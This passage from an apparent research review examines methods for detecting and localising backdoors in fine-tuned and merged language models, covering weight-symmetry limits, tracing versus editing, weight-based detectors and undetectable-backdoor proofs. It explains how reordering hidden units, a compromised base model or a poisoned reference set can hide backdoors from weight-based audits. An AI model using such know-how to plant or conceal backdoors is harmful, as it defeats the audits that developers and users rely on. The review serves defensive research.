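2. Discard the remainder and check that the backdoor still works. Antoun and colleagues used a similar rule for their autoencoders. They counted an ablation only if the model still switched language on at least half of the triggered prompts after the autoencoder had reconstructed its activations.
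3. Remove the subcomponents that only triggered prompts need, and measure ASR and clean accuracy. Compare the result with removing random subcomponents of similar size and with removing the same number of leading singular components.
4. Add the same subcomponents to a clean fine-tune and see whether the backdoor appears.
5. Repeat the decomposition from other random starts.

Evaluations should record the payload's margin along with ASR, for both the backdoored and the control model, with and without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues point out that comparing margins across these four conditions does not require the internal mechanisms to be additive.

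If the test succeeded on a single fine-tune, the next step would be to try it on a merged model. Averaging only rescales a contributor's rank-one change, so an investigator could compare each subcomponent of the merged change with the weight changes of the suspected contributors. TIES and DARE would make this harder because they delete individual entries. For example, a 2-by-2 matrix of ones has rank one, but setting any one entry to zero raises its rank to two. In a large matrix, deleting entries could split a backdoor from one subcomponent into many.

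## Limits on what attribution to weights can show

Even a decomposition that passed all of these tests would describe just one set of weights, and many other sets compute exactly the same function.

### One function, many sets of weights

The hidden units of an MLP have no natural order. Let W_in be the matrix that feeds them, W_out the matrix that reads them, and P a permutation matrix, which only reorders. The matrices

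W_in′ = P W_in and W_out′ = W_out Pᵀ

produce the same output as the originals for every input, because the activation function treats each hidden unit separately and PᵀP is the identity. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. According to *Model Merging* (2026), a network whose hidden layers have widths d₁ to d_L has d₁! × … × d_L! such arrangements. A single layer of ten hidden units already has 3,628,800.

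The weight change depends on the order of the hidden neurons. Suppose that the base model's W_in has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and that another model has the same rows in the opposite order, with W_out reordered to match. The two models behave identically, but subtracting the base W_in from the other leaves the rows (−1, 2) and (1, −2). Every entry has changed, and ΔW is √2 times as large as the base matrix in Frobenius norm. ΔW has rank one, so singular value decomposition returns a single strong direction.

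Thoroughly reordering the rows of a large matrix also produces a difference of about √2 times the original size if the rows are unrelated. This difference is more than a thousand times as large as the changes from clean fine-tuning in Khilar's models, so it would hide them.

This affects every method that subtracts matrices entry by entry, including salience, the singular directions of ΔW, weight patching and the fitting of merging coefficients. It doesn't affect comparisons of the residual stream or the outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues confirmed this on their own backdoored models. After they reordered the hidden units, the weight readings no longer revealed the backdoors, but the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining still did. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) uses the same symmetry in a defence.

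Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the base model's hidden units in the same order, because it starts from that order and changes each weight only slightly. Because these changes are small, an investigator should usually be able to undo a reordering by matching each hidden unit to the base unit it most resembles. Networks have other symmetries, so matching units would not give all equivalent models the same weights. Two models trained from different random starts may have no good match between their units, in which case "the same neuron" has no clear meaning.

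### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Investigators often locate a behaviour in the weights to edit it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact helps with editing it. They used 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could complete correctly, such as which country a city is in.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which made the model lose the answer, and then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring MLPs. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returned. Separately, they used an editing method called ROME, which makes a rank-one change to the writing matrix of one MLP, to make the model give a false answer. They scored each edit by

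rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. If tracing shows which layer to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there.

At layer 6, where ROME normally operates, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

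One reason is that the edits worked almost everywhere. The average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also held for other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases, and for other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, which most resembles removing a backdoor. Across all the editing methods and objectives, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variance.

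Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that editing one layer can override the others' contributions. On this view, tracing can correctly identify where the information travels without showing where to intervene. Khilar's results fit this pattern, since resetting the scanned weights left the backdoor working, while an edit to matrices of the same kind removed it.

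Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) later qualified the finding in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, arguing that the kind of localisation matters. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to find the parts of a model that extract an answer and put it into words. Guo and colleagues instead searched for the MLPs that look up a fact. For a dataset of athletes and their sports, these were in the layers where a simple classifier could suddenly read the sport from the activations.

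Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the parts that each localisation method had chosen, using the same number of parameters for each method. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when questions were made multiple-choice, and the models were slower to relearn the old facts. Guo and colleagues did not study backdoors, but by analogy, a repair might last longer if it changed the weights that recognise the trigger rather than those that express the payload.

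*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked words rather than writing from left to right. The profiles across layers had a correlation of 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. The GPT-J comparison instead tested whether tracing predicts which facts are easy to edit at a single layer, layer 6. Tracing may identify a good region to edit on average but predict little about how easy an individual fact is to edit.

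The traced location can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that sets of whole components stayed stable across inputs but overlapped heavily between tasks, while sets of neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

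### Successful edits as evidence of location

If tracing can't predict where an edit will work, a successful edit may also be poor evidence of location. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* with an edit meant to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. They trained classifiers on the output of each attention head to distinguish true from false answers, then chose the 16 most informative of the 1,024 heads.

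Adding a "truthful" direction at the chosen heads worked much better than adding one at 16 random heads. This is weaker evidence of location than it appears, because the direction came from the same activations used to choose the heads, so the method was likely to work best there. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edit separately for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen one. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these each matched the effect of fine-tuning throughout the model, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

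A control edit at a random place is therefore a fair comparison only if the investigator tried equally hard to make it work. Khilar's edits for random tokens were not optimised in this way, so a better edit elsewhere might also have removed the backdoor. Because the experiment added a behaviour rather than removing one, it bears most directly on tests of sufficiency. A model may have more places where an edit can add a behaviour than where an edit can remove one.

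*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared localised weight edits with ordinary training on corrected behaviour in five families of language models. Localised editing had a stable advantage in only one family, and none of the low-compute measurements tried beforehand predicted where it would do better.

Researchers could judge localisation methods more directly if they already knew which weights stored the behaviour. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one attribution method to supply this answer is circular, because another method can then score well just by agreeing with it. Its testbed fixes which parameters will store a piece of knowledge before the model is trained on it. Researchers could do the same for backdoors by letting poisoned training change only selected weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues came close with their whale backdoor in the reading matrices, but they restricted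 training to whole classes of matrices rather than to selected weights within them.

### What is lost without trusted references

Most methods that read weights find a backdoor by subtraction, so their results depend on what the investigator subtracts. Khilar measured this dependence for the trigger "Zenith protocol:" in three backdoored models. The table gives the ranks of two trigger tokens and of the highest-ranked token that occurred only in decoys.

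| Reference model | "Zen" | "protocol" | Best decoy token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest twin, standardised scores | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 12, 103 |
| Clean fine-tune without the phrases | 12, 37, 24 | 1, 2, 1 | 3, 8, 6 |
| Base model only | 20, 168, 250 | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 15, 14 |

The trigger stood out most clearly against the honest twin, but a real investigator cannot train one without the attacker's data. When only the base model was used as the reference, "Zen" ranked as low as 250th. Standardisation also improved the result in the first row, so the choice of reference does not explain the whole difference.

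A mathematical substitute for clean fine-tunes did not work reliably. Khilar used only the base model and removed the two strongest singular directions, which should mostly reflect changes common to all fine-tunes. "Protocol" then ranked 2,628th, 2nd and 1st in the three models. When five directions were removed, it fell to about 34,000th in one model and 3,400th in another. Performance can drop even further without a base model, as it did for Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor.

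A compromised base model causes a different kind of failure. Let W₀ be the clean weights, B a backdoor already present in the base, and T the change from an honest fine-tune. Subtraction gives

ΔW = (W₀ + B + T) − (W₀ + B) = T

and the backdoor has disappeared from the evidence. Clean fine-tunes of the same base do not help, because they contain B as well. Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues both assume a trustworthy base.

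Merging doesn't dilute a backdoor in the base model as it does one from a contributor, because the base enters the merged model with a coefficient of one. The contributors' training may still weaken it. If it survives, removing any one contributor changes little, so leave-one-out attribution assigns almost no blame to any of them. A developer who knows the trigger can recognise this case by testing the base model alone.

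The clean fine-tunes need to be trustworthy too. Salience measures the size of a difference and ignores its sign, so if the reference contains a backdoor, its trigger may stand out in every suspect, including clean ones. A backdoored model among the five used for standardisation could instead hide the same trigger in a suspect, because it would take part in four of the ten pairs and raise both the mean and the standard deviation for its trigger token. Repeating the analysis with a different reference would expose a backdoor in the reference more easily than one in the standardisation set.

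### Weight-based detectors on larger models

Some detectors only classify a model as clean or backdoored, without identifying a trigger or a location. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five statistics from the singular values and related properties of the changes to each of the query, key, value and output weights in attention. A simple classifier trained on the resulting 20 numbers made no mistakes on unseen adapters for three base models with two to three billion parameters. But training it required examples of poisoned adapters. According to Khilar, the collection contained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

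*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested simpler statistics on adapters that classify prompts as malicious or harmless. A trigger phrase citing a technical standard made malicious prompts pass as harmless. Lelle measured the size of the change to each changed matrix, corrected for the matrix's dimensions, and then took either the average or the spread of these values across all the matrices.

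The table reports the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

| Statistic | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the sizes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.56 |
| Average size | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |

Random variation between training runs explains the fall in detection performance from the 1.5B model to the 7B model. Poisoning shifted the spread by about four times its standard deviation among clean adapters in the 1.5B model, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation in the 7B model. Some of the 7B adapters had seen only three to five poisoned examples and barely had a working backdoor, but detection also failed when the backdoor was effective. The three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had a mean attack success rate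 of 96 per cent, and their mean score equalled that of the clean adapters.

This is weak evidence for a general law of scale. The 7B test had four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, so an AUC of 0.645 means the poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of the 76 clean-poisoned pairs. The study compares only two sizes of one model family. The spread also failed on the 1B Llama model, where the average size worked perfectly, though on just six adapters. The choice of statistic evidently has to suit the base model, whatever its size. It also has to suit the adapter's rank, because a threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

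A behavioural test transferred better. It added various phrases to the prompts and looked for any with an unusually strong effect. With the threshold from the 1.5B model, it flagged all six poisoned 7B adapters in a small trial and passed the one clean adapter.

Lelle's results also show that a detector's strongest signal need not come from the backdoor's location. In the 1.5B model, poisoning most enlarged the change to the MLP's gate matrix, by 2.9 per cent. In a patching experiment on one pair of adapters, however, the MLP's writing matrix had the largest effect. Patching it lowered the response to the trigger from 73 to 3 per cent, while patching the gate matrix lowered it to 10 per cent. In the 7B model, poisoning most enlarged the change to a third matrix.

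The US research programme TrojAI tested backdoor detectors on a much wider range of models and reached similar conclusions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), as quoted by Khilar, says that weight analysis worked best on smaller models with reference sets available and became much worse on large, complex architectures. The report also examines how far detectors overfit, which is a concern because classifiers trained on a fixed collection of backdoored models may learn patterns specific to how that collection was made.

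### Language models that read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) try to do without both the base model and the collection of backdoored examples. They train a three-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about another network's weights, such as whether that network has dead neurons or an unusually strong path through attention. Each row of a weight matrix becomes one input token, labeled with the matrix it came from.

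The training set contained about 4,400 tiny transformers with ten kinds of deliberate defect but no backdoors. To test for backdoors, Kabra and colleagues asked 13 questions about each network and combined the answers into a suspicion score. The AUC was 0.93 on the simplest type of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four types. The next table gives one breakdown by type, with a statistic the researchers designed by hand for comparison.

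| Backdoor | Hand-designed statistic | Weight oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained to look statistically normal | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Faint backdoor | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The statistic detects strong paths through attention, which a trigger in the last position barely depends on. The oracle was more consistent, but its score also dropped for this type of trigger, so it seems to rely partly on the same paths. According to Kabra and colleagues, it detects statistical correlates rather than the mechanism.

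At one threshold, the oracle caught 94 per cent of the straightforward backdoors and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. If ten models in a thousand had such a backdoor, it would flag about nine of them along with 198 clean ones.

The tested networks had one layer and about 2,000 parameters. At one token per row of 4,096 weights, a seven-billion-parameter model would need about 1.7 million tokens. Kabra and colleagues suggest compressing the weights first, but nobody knows whether the signs of a backdoor would survive compression.

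### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Some limits would remain even with better detectors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that an attacker can build certain backdoored models that no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem) can distinguish from honestly trained ones. Such a backdoor works only for someone who holds a secret key, whereas anyone might find an inherent trigger by optimisation.

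The proofs rest on different assumptions depending on what the auditor can see. One construction builds a check for digital signatures into the model, so that only the holder of the signing key can produce a valid trigger. An auditor who can query the model but not inspect it cannot detect this backdoor. Another construction, for two-layer networks with random hidden features, stays undetectable even when the auditor has all the weights. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so even proof that the training algorithm ran as prescribed would not rule out the backdoor. This result assumes that certain problems of finding a hidden direction in noisy data are intractable, which researchers believe but have not proved.

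Khilar summarises two extensions from 2026. Choudhary and colleagues plant computationally undetectable backdoors in the parameters of pre-trained image networks. Bogdanov and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for a class of deep feedforward networks, even an auditor with all the weights and unlimited computing power cannot detect the backdoor.

These results also limit localisation, because a method that returned a suspicious location for backdoored models and none for clean ones would be a detector. A method that recovered a working trigger would also be one, since the auditor could test the trigger.

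The 2022 proofs do not rule out the methods that researchers use on fine-tuned models. The proofs compare a backdoored model with the models that honest training could have produced. An auditor who also has the exact base model can see what changed, so an attacker would have to make the changes look like honest fine-tuning. The attacker in these proofs also constructs the model or controls its randomness, whereas most backdoors in the merging and fine-tuning literature come from training on poisoned examples.

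### Whatever poisoning installs can be learned

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this difference is decisive. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. In Kaneko's setting, V can affect the model only through the labels of the poisoned training set S. The architecture, initial weights and random numbers must not depend on it. The trained model then gives a classifier,

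h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B checks whether the payload appears on input x. If the payload appears on 95 per cent of triggered inputs and 2 per cent of others, h_S misclassifies 5 per cent of the first kind and 2 per cent of the second. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned V.

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn the trigger rule V equally well. Poisoning can therefore install only rules that such a defender could also learn efficiently. A secret key doesn't prevent this, because it affects the weights only through the labels. Merging should not change the argument as long as the defender can repeat the merge and the other contributors' models do not depend on V.

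Kaneko tested the dilemma on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, the payload appears when the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, it appears when the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction of the rule was 85 to 93 per cent accurate. On the hard rule, both were close to 50 per cent, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

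The defender in this argument already has many correctly labelled triggers. Kaneko says the result concerns reconstruction, rather than detecting a backdoor or finding its first trigger. In another experiment, the defender got the labels by running an existing trigger-search method on the backdoored model. This worked when the trigger required a few strings to be present together, but most runs failed when it required ten.

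The result also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly or optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key. Khilar presents the salience results as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but the theorem guarantees only that a second network exists that recognises the same inputs. That network's weights may be arranged quite differently, so the theorem does not guarantee that a trigger will be legible in the weight change.
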